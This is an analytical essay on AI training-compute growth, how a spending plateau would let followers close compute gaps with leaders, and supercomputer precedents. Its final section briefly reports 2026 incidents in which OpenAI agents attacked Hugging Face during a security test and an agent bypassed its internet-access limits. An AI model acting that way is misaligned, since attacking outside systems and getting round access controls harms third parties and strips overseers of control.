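# Narrowing AI leads and the spread of frontier-scale compute after a spending plateau

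## Spending growth, hardware gains and what a plateau changes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Doing this over trillions of words takes so many operations that the totals are written in powers of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (2023), and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (late 2023).

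In 2024 the institute summarised the trend as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Its researchers checked this by extrapolating from GPT-3. The largest model of December 2023 should have used 4 × 10^25 FLOP if growth was 4× a year, or 8 × 10^25 FLOP if it was 5×. Gemini Ultra's compute fell between the two.

Most of that growth came from developers spending more money, and budgets can stop rising. In a spending plateau, the leading developers' yearly spending on compute stays flat, so their compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Companies and states with smaller budgets could then catch up if they kept raising theirs. This scenario is hypothetical, since the largest spenders are still increasing their spending as of late 2026.

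### Where the growth comes from

The compute in a training run, measured in FLOP, equals the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, times the running time in seconds, times the share of peak speed the software uses. In the LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) gives typical values for 2024: 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for three and a half months at 40% of peak speed. That comes to between 3 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

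Epoch AI has measured how fast the main factors in training compute grew in the largest runs since 2018. The number of chips rose 1.69× a year, running time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. These multiply to about 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.2× Epoch gets by measuring training compute directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Software may also have used the chips about 1.1× more efficiently each year, but Epoch left this out because only 22 models had usable data.

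Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate, because a developer that stretches a run too far ends up with a model built on old chips and methods, and would have done better to start later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could make up for the lost growth in compute by using more chips at once, but they would have to spend more money.

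Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. For studying a plateau, it is more useful to split growth in compute into growth in each of these. The hardware rate is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar, or price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models is growing 5× a year, the cost of training 3.5×, and chip performance per dollar 1.49×.

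The last two multiply to 5.2, roughly the 5× that the institute observes. The 3.5× already includes the growth in running time, because a run that occupies the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Multiplying by another 1.4 for longer runs would count that growth twice.

The figures fit together less closely than they appear to, because the 5× trend starts in 2020 and the 1.49× trend in 2023. Hardware price-performance also improved unevenly, barely moving until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An older Epoch estimate of the hardware rate was 1.35× a year, with an interval from 1.25× to 1.47×.

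### What remains when budgets stop rising

In a plateau, the annual growth factor for spending falls from 3.5 to 1, so training compute grows only through hardware gains, at 1.49× a year instead of 5×. A tenfold increase then takes 5.8 years, up from 1.4. Over three years, the leaders' compute grows by a factor of 3.3, compared with 125 under the old trend.

A developer with a flat budget can still put more compute into its largest training run by running it for longer. Going from three and a half months to nine on the same machines would multiply the run's compute by 2.6, more than two years of hardware progress would. This gain comes only once, and the extra months use chip time that would otherwise go to experiments or serving customers.

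Nesov based his projection of the slowdown on actual training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5bn to build. For 2026 he used the site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at a cost of $22–28bn. Over those four years, raw computing speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55× a year, while the cost of a system rises 2.35× a year. If costs kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140bn in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and $770bn in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had by then become far more capable.

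If funding levels off after 2028, growth drops to 1.4× a year, Nesov's figure for price-performance. The machines would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that at the slower rate would take another 22 years, to about 2050. This scenario follows if AI brings no transformative commercial success by around 2029 and no other breakthrough comes along. Nesov said he could not confidently rule that out, though he did not present it as his main expectation.

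The main objection in the comments was that Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make, and slower spending growth should squeeze that margin, so a flat budget would buy more chips. One commenter proposed estimating compute from supply instead, by multiplying the performance of each square millimetre of chip by the area that factories produce. With production growing 1.3× a year and performance 1.2×, compute would still grow 1.56× a year after the slowdown.

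Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of the full cost of a training system, and that removing them entirely would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. If margins collapsed early, the gain would come in the 2020s and sharpen the contrast with the following decades. According to a later comment, Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing it would save less than one year. Nesov also doubted that higher production would help. More factory output helps a company with a fixed budget only if it makes chips cheaper, and he expected no fall in the cost per unit of area because manufacturing keeps getting more complicated.

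The two converged on about 1.55× a year and a date around 2045. But Nesov reached those figures by letting investment grow 1.1× a year on top of 1.4× from hardware, so spending no longer strictly plateaus. He also doubted that the path would be smooth, and expected a painful bust in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base.

| Growth per year | Basis | Tenfold increase | 2,000-fold increase |
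|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Epoch AI, trend since 2020 | 1.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 3.55× | Nesov, 2022–2026 | 1.8 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.56× | Supply-side estimate in the comments | 5.2 years | 17 years |
| 1.49× | Epoch AI, chip price-performance since 2023 | 5.8 years | 19 years |
| 1.4× | Nesov, price-performance of whole systems | 6.8 years | 23 years |

Another commenter argued in the opposite direction, that the rate of hardware improvement might itself fall towards zero. Better chips require ever more research, and chip sales pay for it, so if spending on chips stops growing, research budgets stop growing too. Nesov answered that advances in chipmaking take many years, so the investment of the 2020s may still be producing gains in the 2030s, and that the long-run trend is an anchor for estimates, not a guarantee. The assumption that the hardware rate will hold seems to me the weakest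 part of the calculation.

 Every measurement of the hardware rate comes from years in which chip sales were rising.

### Spending in late 2026

Budgets have not plateaued yet. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet totalled $410bn in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts the 2026 total at about $750bn, 1.8 times as much.

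| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Guidance beyond 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9bn | about $220bn | significant increase in 2027 |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $195–205bn | significant increase in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn | none in the coverage cited here |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn | 2027 budget unfinished |

Amazon's plan, which includes robots and satellites as well as data centres, compares with $128bn in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The quarterly figure and the guidance for 2027 come from an account of Amazon's earnings call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Alphabet's quarterly spending more than doubled in a year (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*), and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors she still expects capital expenditure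 "to increase significantly in 2027" (TheWrap, 2026, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). Meta has not settled next year's budget but expects "to continue investing aggressively" (Meta, 2026).

Microsoft spent less than the $50bn it had projected for the quarter. The company blamed late deliveries of data-centre capacity, as CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reported, and denied any change of plan. It expects to spend more than $50bn in the December quarter, according to ANI's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026).

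Forecasts for 2027 are higher still. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre companies will spend up to $1,163bn, about $163bn more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

The spending is straining company finances, though. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $42.4bn over twelve months. Alphabet's was minus $9.07bn in a single quarter, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), and Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500bn in value the day after it published the results. Oracle, a smaller builder of data centres, now expects its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next. In July, UBS analysts quoted in The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) saw "limited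 visibility on capex beyond 2027". The guidance therefore rules out a near-term plateau among the biggest spenders but leaves the years after 2027 open.

Capital expenditure is a rough guide to training budgets because it also pays for buildings, chips that answer users' questions and chips that other companies rent. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Total spending has grown 1.8× in a year, more slowly than the cost of training a frontier model, which has grown 3.5×. Multiplying spending growth by the rate of hardware improvement gives 2.7× a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5× for growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. If the largest runs could grow only as fast as that supply, a tenfold increase in their compute would take about two and a half years. Growth in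 training compute could therefore slow considerably before any budget stops rising.

The data centres under construction support the same conclusion. Nesov's system for 2026 is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips, and the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has the capacity of 1.5 million. His system for 2028 would need about 15 million, while Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so the shortfall does not prove a slowdown, but Nesov thought that single sites on the scale of his 2028 system might not arrive until 2029–2031.

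### Leaders, followers and the distance between them

A leader is a developer that trains at or near the largest scale of the day. A follower trains with at least several times less compute. The gap between them has two measures, which can move in different directions.

The compute gap is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's at the same moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the compute the follower has now. If the leader's largest run used 10^27 FLOP and the follower's used 10^26, the compute gap is 10. If the leader has been growing 5× a year, it passed 10^26 FLOP 1.4 years ago, so the calendar lag is 1.4 years. If both then grow at the plateau's hardware rate of 1.49× a year for a long time, the gap stays at 10, but the lag grows to 5.8 years because the leader's last tenfold increase took that long. The follower can close the gap only by growing faster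 than the hardware rate.

Frontier scale means within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. A follower can still train at frontier scale, as the one with 10^26 FLOP just does. If the largest run grows 5× a year, the boundary would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP after twelve months, and the follower would need five times its present compute to stay at frontier scale. In a spending plateau, the boundary would rise to about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the follower could reach on an unchanged budget through cheaper hardware alone.

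## How fast the compute gap would close

A follower closes the gap by growing faster than the leader, and the two growth rates determine how long this takes. Suppose the leader has G times the follower's training compute on the day the plateau begins. If the hardware rate is h, a flat budget buys h times as much compute each year, and after t years the leader's compute has grown by a factor of h^t. The follower buys the same hardware but also multiplies its spending by s every year, so its compute has grown by (s × h)^t. Dividing the leader's compute by the follower's cancels the hardware term and leaves a gap of G / s^t. The gap reaches 1 when s^t equals G, which happens after

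t = ln G / ln s

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Cheaper chips help both sides equally, so the result depends only on the starting gap and the follower's spending growth.

| Compute gap at the start | Spending grows 1.5× a year | 2× a year | 3× a year | 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |
| 10× | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |
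| 30× | 8.4 years | 4.9 years | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 100× | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 years |

The last column uses the rate at which the cost of frontier training has been rising, so it describes a follower that keeps increasing its spending at the leaders' old rate after they have stopped doing so. The 10× row also gives the time a developer 100 times behind would need to reach frontier scale, because that requires narrowing the gap by a factor of ten.

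These times are short, but catching up requires a lot of money. Both sides pay the same price for compute, so the follower can match the leader only by matching its budget. A follower that starts 10 or 100 times behind has to multiply its yearly spending by that factor.

If the leader's spending still grows slightly, by a factor of r a year, and the follower's grows by a factor of s, the gap shrinks by a factor of s / r each year, and closing a gap of G takes ln G / ln (s / r) years. With r at 1.1, the figure Nesov used for slow investment growth, closing a 10× gap takes 3.9 years instead of 3.3 for a follower that doubles its spending yearly, and 7.4 years instead of 5.7 for one that raises it by half. Without a plateau, r is about 3.5, and a 10× gap grows to 31× in two years even if the follower doubles its spending every year.

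### Slower hardware and other delays

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a follower under such controls may have to use chips that improve more slowly than the leader's. If the follower's hardware improves by a factor of f a year, its compute grows by a factor of s × f a year, and the catch-up time becomes ln G / ln(s × f / h). The table below applies this formula to a 10× gap, with the leader's hardware improving 1.49× a year. The follower's slower rates are assumptions.

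| Follower's hardware rate | Spending grows 1.5× a year | 2× a year | 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49×, same as the leader | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.25× | 10.0 years | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1×, no improvement | over 300 years | 7.8 years | 3.3 years |

Under strict controls, a follower with stagnant hardware has to raise its spending by 49% a year just to stop the gap from widening, so a 50% annual increase barely narrows it. Its slower hardware also means it has to outspend the leader to reach parity, and by a larger multiple if it raises its spending more slowly. If it doubles its spending each year, it reaches parity after 7.8 years, when it is spending almost 23 times as much as the leader. If it triples its spending each year, it reaches parity at about 3.7 times the leader's budget.

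A constant price disadvantage doesn't change how long a given compute gap takes to close. If the follower's chips cost twice as much for the same computing power but improve at the same rate as the leader's, the follower eventually spends twice as much as the leader for equal compute.

The leader can also keep its advantage for a while without a bigger budget by putting more of its existing budget into one run. The one-off 2.6-fold gain from a longer run would take a follower that doubles its spending every year another 1.4 years to match. The follower can lengthen its own runs too, and if both do so, the effect cancels out.

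The formula treats spending as the cost of the chip time a run uses, but the delay could be longer if the leader's spending on new chips levels off instead. Its fleet's computing power would keep growing faster than hardware improves for some years, because each year's purchases would be much larger than the old ones they replace. Suppose chips last four years and spending on them grew 3.5× a year before leveling off. The fleet's computing power would rise almost tenfold over the next four years, compared with 4.9-fold from hardware gains alone. This extra factor of two could delay the same follower by up to a year.

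The starting gap is also uncertain. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates some of it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size shifts the catch-up time by 1.1 years for a follower that doubles its spending each year, and by 1.9 years for one that raises it by half each year.

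### Compute gap and calendar lag

In the first years of a plateau, the compute gap can shrink while the calendar lag grows. The following example illustrates this using the growth rates above and is not a published forecast.

In the same example, the leader is at 10^27 FLOP and the follower is at 10^26, which puts it 1.4 years behind after both have grown 5× a year. The leader's spending then plateaus, so its compute grows 1.49× a year, while the follower doubles its spending each year and its compute grows 2.98×. The last column shows the lag in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. This lag is calculated assuming that those gains are 3× a year and that both sides have them at the same time.

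| Years into the plateau | Leader, 10^26 FLOP | Follower, 10^26 FLOP | Compute gap | Calendar lag | Lag in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10× | 1.4 years | 0.85 years |
| 1 | 15 | 3.0 | 5× | 1.8 years | 1.04 years |
| 2.1 | 23 | 10 | 2.3× | 2.1 years | 0.56 years |
| 3 | 33 | 26 | 1.25× | 0.6 years | 0.15 years |
| 3.3 | 38 | 38 | 1× | 0 | 0 |

The lag rises at first because the follower is covering a range of compute that the leader crossed quickly. The leader went from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in 1.4 years, and the follower, growing more slowly, needs 2.1 years. It reaches 10^27 FLOP 2.1 years after the leader did. Beyond that level the leader's growth slowed, so the follower covers in one month what took the leader 2.7 months, and the lag falls to zero within another 1.2 years.

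During the first two years, the leader would seem to be pulling away if its lead were measured in months, even though its advantage in compute had fallen by three quarters. The lag would peak at 2.9 years if the follower raised its spending by half each year, and at 1.5 years if it tripled its spending each year. For the lag not to rise at all, the follower's compute would have to grow at least 5× a year, which means raising spending about 3.4-fold each year.

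If the follower's budget plateaus too, the gap stays at 10× and the lag grows by about nine months every year until it settles at 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a scenario of this kind, in which developers finish the clusters already under construction, investment then levels off, and only one or two companies sustain the top level of spending. In that scenario, only three notable models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, the same number as the historical median.

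Shared algorithmic progress shortens the lag because both sides cover any given range of effective compute faster. In the example, the lag starts at 0.85 years, peaks at 1.05 years just over a year into the plateau, and then falls to zero. If both budgets plateaued, it would settle at about 1.5 years instead of 5.8. The compute gap still takes 3.3 years to close because shared algorithms cancel out of the ratio, as shared hardware does.

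### The pause after GPT-4

The largest training runs have already gone through one period of slow growth. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra reached 5 × 10^25 that December. The next larger known model was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Over the 23 months before Grok-3's release, the largest known run grew only 2.4-fold, or 1.6× a year, close to the hardware rate.

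Many other developers reached GPT-4's scale in the meantime. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. More than twenty of the 33 came out before Grok-3. They came from eleven developers, including a French start-up and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The next table compares some of these models with the largest run before and after Grok-3.

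| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Gap to Gemini Ultra | Gap to Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3× | 12× |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu AI, China) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.4× | 13× |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance, China) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.0× | 18× |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, France) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.4× | 22× |
| Metabrain (Aramco, Saudi Arabia) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.5× | 42× |

All five were well within frontier scale while Gemini Ultra was the largest model, but fell outside it once Grok-3 was released. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the models on the list, and 19 of those used less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute. A follower that doubles its spending every year needs 3.2 years to make up the ninefold increase in compute from Gemini Ultra to Grok-3.

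The jump also restored the old trend. From GPT-4 to Grok-3, the largest known run grew 22-fold in 23 months, or 5.0× a year. The episode therefore supports one part of the argument, that when the largest run stops growing quickly, others reach its scale within two years. But spending did not pause during this time, only the growth of the largest run.

Total computing power kept growing fast throughout. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip sales added each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, and growth has since slowed to 2.5× a year. The leaders used their new chips for things other than larger training runs. A 2025 article on the reasons in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, included an estimate by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year, compared with the roughly 25,000 older chips that trained GPT-4. A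 run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's chips, and probably more, occupying around half its supply for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to run research experiments and to answer users' questions, which took 44% of its computing power by one estimate.

Developers had also found that they could improve existing models by training them further to reason through problems step by step. For a time, this brought gains comparable to those from a larger initial training run at a small fraction of the cost. Epoch AI could not estimate the compute of these reasoning models from their benchmark scores, so its figures for the largest known run may understate growth.

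The largest model share, meaning the share of all training compute that goes into the largest single run, probably fell during the pause. The followers caught up with individual models while the leaders' total resources kept growing, so the leaders could make a large jump whenever they concentrated their chips again. In a real spending plateau they would have less room to do this, because their fleets would eventually grow only at the hardware rate. But a leader with a low largest model share could still make one such jump, and followers that had matched its published models would be far behind again.

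### Supercomputers since 1993

Supercomputing has a much longer record of leaders and followers. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. The top machine can stand in for the leader and the 500th for the follower, although a different machine holds 500th place on almost every list. The largest machines mostly belong to government-funded centres with fairly stable budgets (The Next Platform, 2019). In that respect, supercomputing is closer to a spending plateau than the pause after GPT-4 was.

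The speeds below are in trillions of operations per second (Tflop/s). The 1993 and 2018 speeds come from *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018), a presentation by Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500 list's editors. For 2008, TOP500 (2008) gives the speed of the top machine and TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) gives that of the last. The 2013 speeds come from insideHPC's *It's Official* (2013) and TOP500's *Highlights* (2013), and both June 2026 speeds come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The ratios and lags are calculated from these speeds.

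| List | No. 1, Tflop/s | No. 500, Tflop/s | Ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.0597 | 0.00042 | 141 | list too new |
| June 2008 | 1,026 | 9.0 | 114 | about 6 years |
| June 2013 | 33,860 | 96.6 | 351 | 5–9 years |
| June 2018 | 122,300 | 716 | 171 | 10 years |
| June 2026 | 2,198,400 | 2,660 | 826 | 13–18 years |

The lag is the time since a No. 1 machine first reached the speed of the current No. 500. In June 2018, the No. 500 machine ran at 716 Tflop/s. The top machine first passed that speed in June 2008, when Roadrunner, at 1,026 Tflop/s, replaced Blue Gene/L, which HPCwire's *The View from the Top* (2008) put at 478 Tflop/s. The lag in June 2018 was therefore ten years. The table gives a range for 2013 and 2026 because the speeds used here are not enough to determine the exact year.

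As growth slowed, the last machine on the list fell further behind by both measures, which suggests that catching up is not automatic. Yearly growth rates fell at different times at the two ends of the list.

| Period | Growth of No. 1 per year | Growth of No. 500 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2008 | 1.92× | 1.94× |
| 2008–2013 | 2.01× | 1.61× |
| 2013–2018 | 1.29× | 1.49× |
| 2018–2026 | 1.43× | 1.18× |

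Before 2008 both ends of the TOP500 list grew at almost the same rate, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Then growth slowed, first at the bottom. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) traces the slowdown to the number of processors in a typical new machine, whose growth fell from 1.29× a year to 1.07×. The speed of each processor kept rising at a steady 1.45× a year. At the old rate, performance grew about 1,000-fold in 11 years. At the new rate, it would grow only about 100-fold in the same time.

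In 2019 Strohmaier attributed the buyers' behaviour to a change in how chips improved. Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could raise clock speeds with each generation without using more power. When that ended, they improved chips by adding processor cores, which speeds up most software less. Commercial buyers, who own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, responded to the poorer value by delaying purchases or buying smaller systems. The government centres at the top saved for an extra year or two and then bought a bigger machine. AI developers with flat budgets could similarly train fewer but larger models, which would keep the compute gap open for longer than the formula suggests.

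By 2013 the large centres could no longer stretch their purchases. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, saw no definitive cause for the slowdown that followed but thought electricity was a major limit. A centre that has used up its power supply has to build a larger facility or wait for more efficient chips. From 2013 to 2018 the top machines improved more slowly than the bottom ones, and the ratio fell from 351 to 171, but the lag still grew, reaching ten years. In the first two years of the worked example above, the gap also shrinks while the lag grows. In supercomputing, the bottom of the list slowed again after 2018, so the catching up stopped before the lag could fall.

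The ratio on any single list depends on whether a new record machine has just arrived. In November 2012 it was 230, and six months later Tianhe-2 pushed it to 351. A new machine had just taken first place on every list in the table from 2008 onwards, so those ratios are reasonably comparable. The 2026 ratio is too high for timing to explain.

The formula can account for this record if the followers' budgets barely grew, and some evidence suggests that they grew slowly. Feldman quoted a market forecast that spending on supercomputer servers would grow 5.8% a year. At that rate, a follower would need about 41 years to close a 10× gap with a leader whose budget stayed flat. We can therefore infer little from the supercomputer record about a follower that doubles its spending every year. The record does show that followers don't necessarily gain on leaders whose budgets are flat, because the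 conditions that limit leaders' spending can also limit followers' spending.

The most recent lists also reflect competition from AI. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that only 27 new machines entered in November 2026, the fewest since the list began, compared with about 190 in a usual list until 2012. TOP500's organisers, quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), said that growth had shifted to AI data centres, and that five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ITPro linked the drop in new machines to shortages of memory and other components, which the largest AI companies are buying up.

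AI followers could run into the same shortage. When chips are scarce, followers pay higher prices or wait longer for delivery, so their compute grows more slowly than their budgets. A plateau in spending by the largest buyers should relieve some of that pressure, because they would no longer raise their bids every year for the same supply.

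## Reasons for a plateau and whether followers would stop too

The catch-up times above are based on the assumption that leaders stop raising their budgets while followers keep raising theirs. Few causes would stop only the leaders, because much of what could keep Microsoft or OpenAI from spending more would also stop a smaller company. The leaders could reach the limit of what any firm can finance, get disappointing returns, or face a shortage of chips or power. They could also choose to hold back, or a government could force them to.

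### A ceiling on finance

If the cost of a leading training system keeps rising as Nesov projected, eventually no company will be able to raise enough money for the next one. Epoch AI notes that hardware costs of hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars would approach single-digit percentages of the world's yearly output. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

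This cause fits the scenario best. If a leader cannot spend more than $140bn a year, a follower that spends $14bn can still double its budget every year and match the leader's spending after 3.3 years.

The follower's ceiling may be lower, however, because how much a company can borrow depends on its revenue and cash. If the follower can't raise more than $50bn a year, its spending levels off after 1.8 years and the leader stays 2.8 times ahead.

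### Disappointing returns

Epoch AI expects investors to expand compute in steps of perhaps tenfold, putting products on the market after each step and seeing what they earn before deciding on the next. A single thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times more, so overestimating the returns would be ruinous.

If one increase in spending earns too little, the leader won't make the next. The followers and their lenders see the same results, so they would probably cut back too. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget and cuts it by a fifth each year, while the leader's stays flat, would have about a twentieth of the leader's budget after three years. Similarly, in supercomputing, commercial buyers near the bottom of the TOP500 list cut back before the government centres at the top did.

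Epoch AI's "conservative" scenario, described earlier, assumes disappointing progress of this kind, and only one or two developers sustain the top level of spending. Spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30bn by 2030, and three notable models a year use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200bn in 2030 and 11 models reach that threshold. The plateau scenario therefore has more concentration, the opposite of what the catch-up formula predicts.

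This is weak evidence that a plateau would concentrate development, because the researchers chose the number of models near the frontier separately from the budget, using the historical median. The $30bn figure also looks low now. Nesov estimates that the largest systems of 2026 already cost nearly that much, and each of the four biggest spenders plans to invest several times more this year. All four could afford a $30bn cluster, so if only one or two companies built one, the others would have decided it wasn't worth the money.

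Returns could also disappoint only at the largest scale. If a $30bn system makes a profit and a $300bn system would not, the leaders stop at $30bn, but a follower with a $3bn system still has a reason to grow. Its investors would have to recognise that the largest systems are unprofitable, rather than AI in general, which is hard while AI shares are falling. A government that funds AI for strategic reasons would depend less on investors' judgement.

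### Scarce chips, power and construction time

During a chip shortage, a few well-funded followers could catch up with the leaders, but followers as a group could not. Suppose chip factories stop expanding, and the five American companies that own about 71% of the world's AI computing power also take 71% of each year's new chips. The followers' combined share is then 29%. They could double it once, to 58%, if the five companies gave up two fifths of their chips, but they could not double it again. A single follower with 1% of the supply could double its share four times, to 16%, and the leaders would still keep most of theirs.

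Power shortages are more likely to slow the largest builders first. A site that draws more than a gigawatt may need its own power plant, and the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. A follower that needs a tenth as much electricity has more places to build.

Epoch AI argues more broadly that larger projects have longer lead times because they require slower kinds of construction. Lead time is the period between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use.

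| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30m | close to zero |
| Buy chips | $30m–1bn | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3bn | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30bn | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30bn | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300bn | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Investors also wait longer to find out what the last investment earned, which delays the next one. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15bn worth of compute, and this stock was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or around 2035 with lengthening lead times.

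On this account, large builders do slow first. Suppose a leader has $30bn of compute, a follower has $3bn, and each needs the full lead time to grow tenfold. The follower reaches $30bn after about 2.5 years. The leader needs about 4.5 years to reach $300bn, so it has roughly $108bn when the follower reaches $30bn, and the gap has fallen from 10× to 3.6×. But the follower then faces the delays that slowed the leader. It follows the leader's path with a constant lag of 2.5 years, so the compute gap keeps shrinking without closing.

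The estimates are rough. Epoch AI uses a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, and considers four months plausible. Some builders have also been faster than usual. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. The essay's forecast was that Meta's Hyperion site would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but the more recent forecast cited earlier is that it will be larger than any of today's data centres by January 2028. The growth of training runs would also slow later than construction, because a developer can keep its largest run growing 5× a year for another year or two by using more of its existing chips for training.

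### Restraint by the leaders

In 2026 some leaders began to hold back deliberately. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider training pause covering its most capable models wherever they could use software tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

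Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the Hugging Face attack when he called for slower progress in September. His other reason was that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make their systems safer. His essay linked to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and its plan had three steps:

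- AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The proposal's second step would need an antitrust exemption, and the third could range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

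On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Smaller research projects continue, and the company will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is also testing a rule that keeps each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days.

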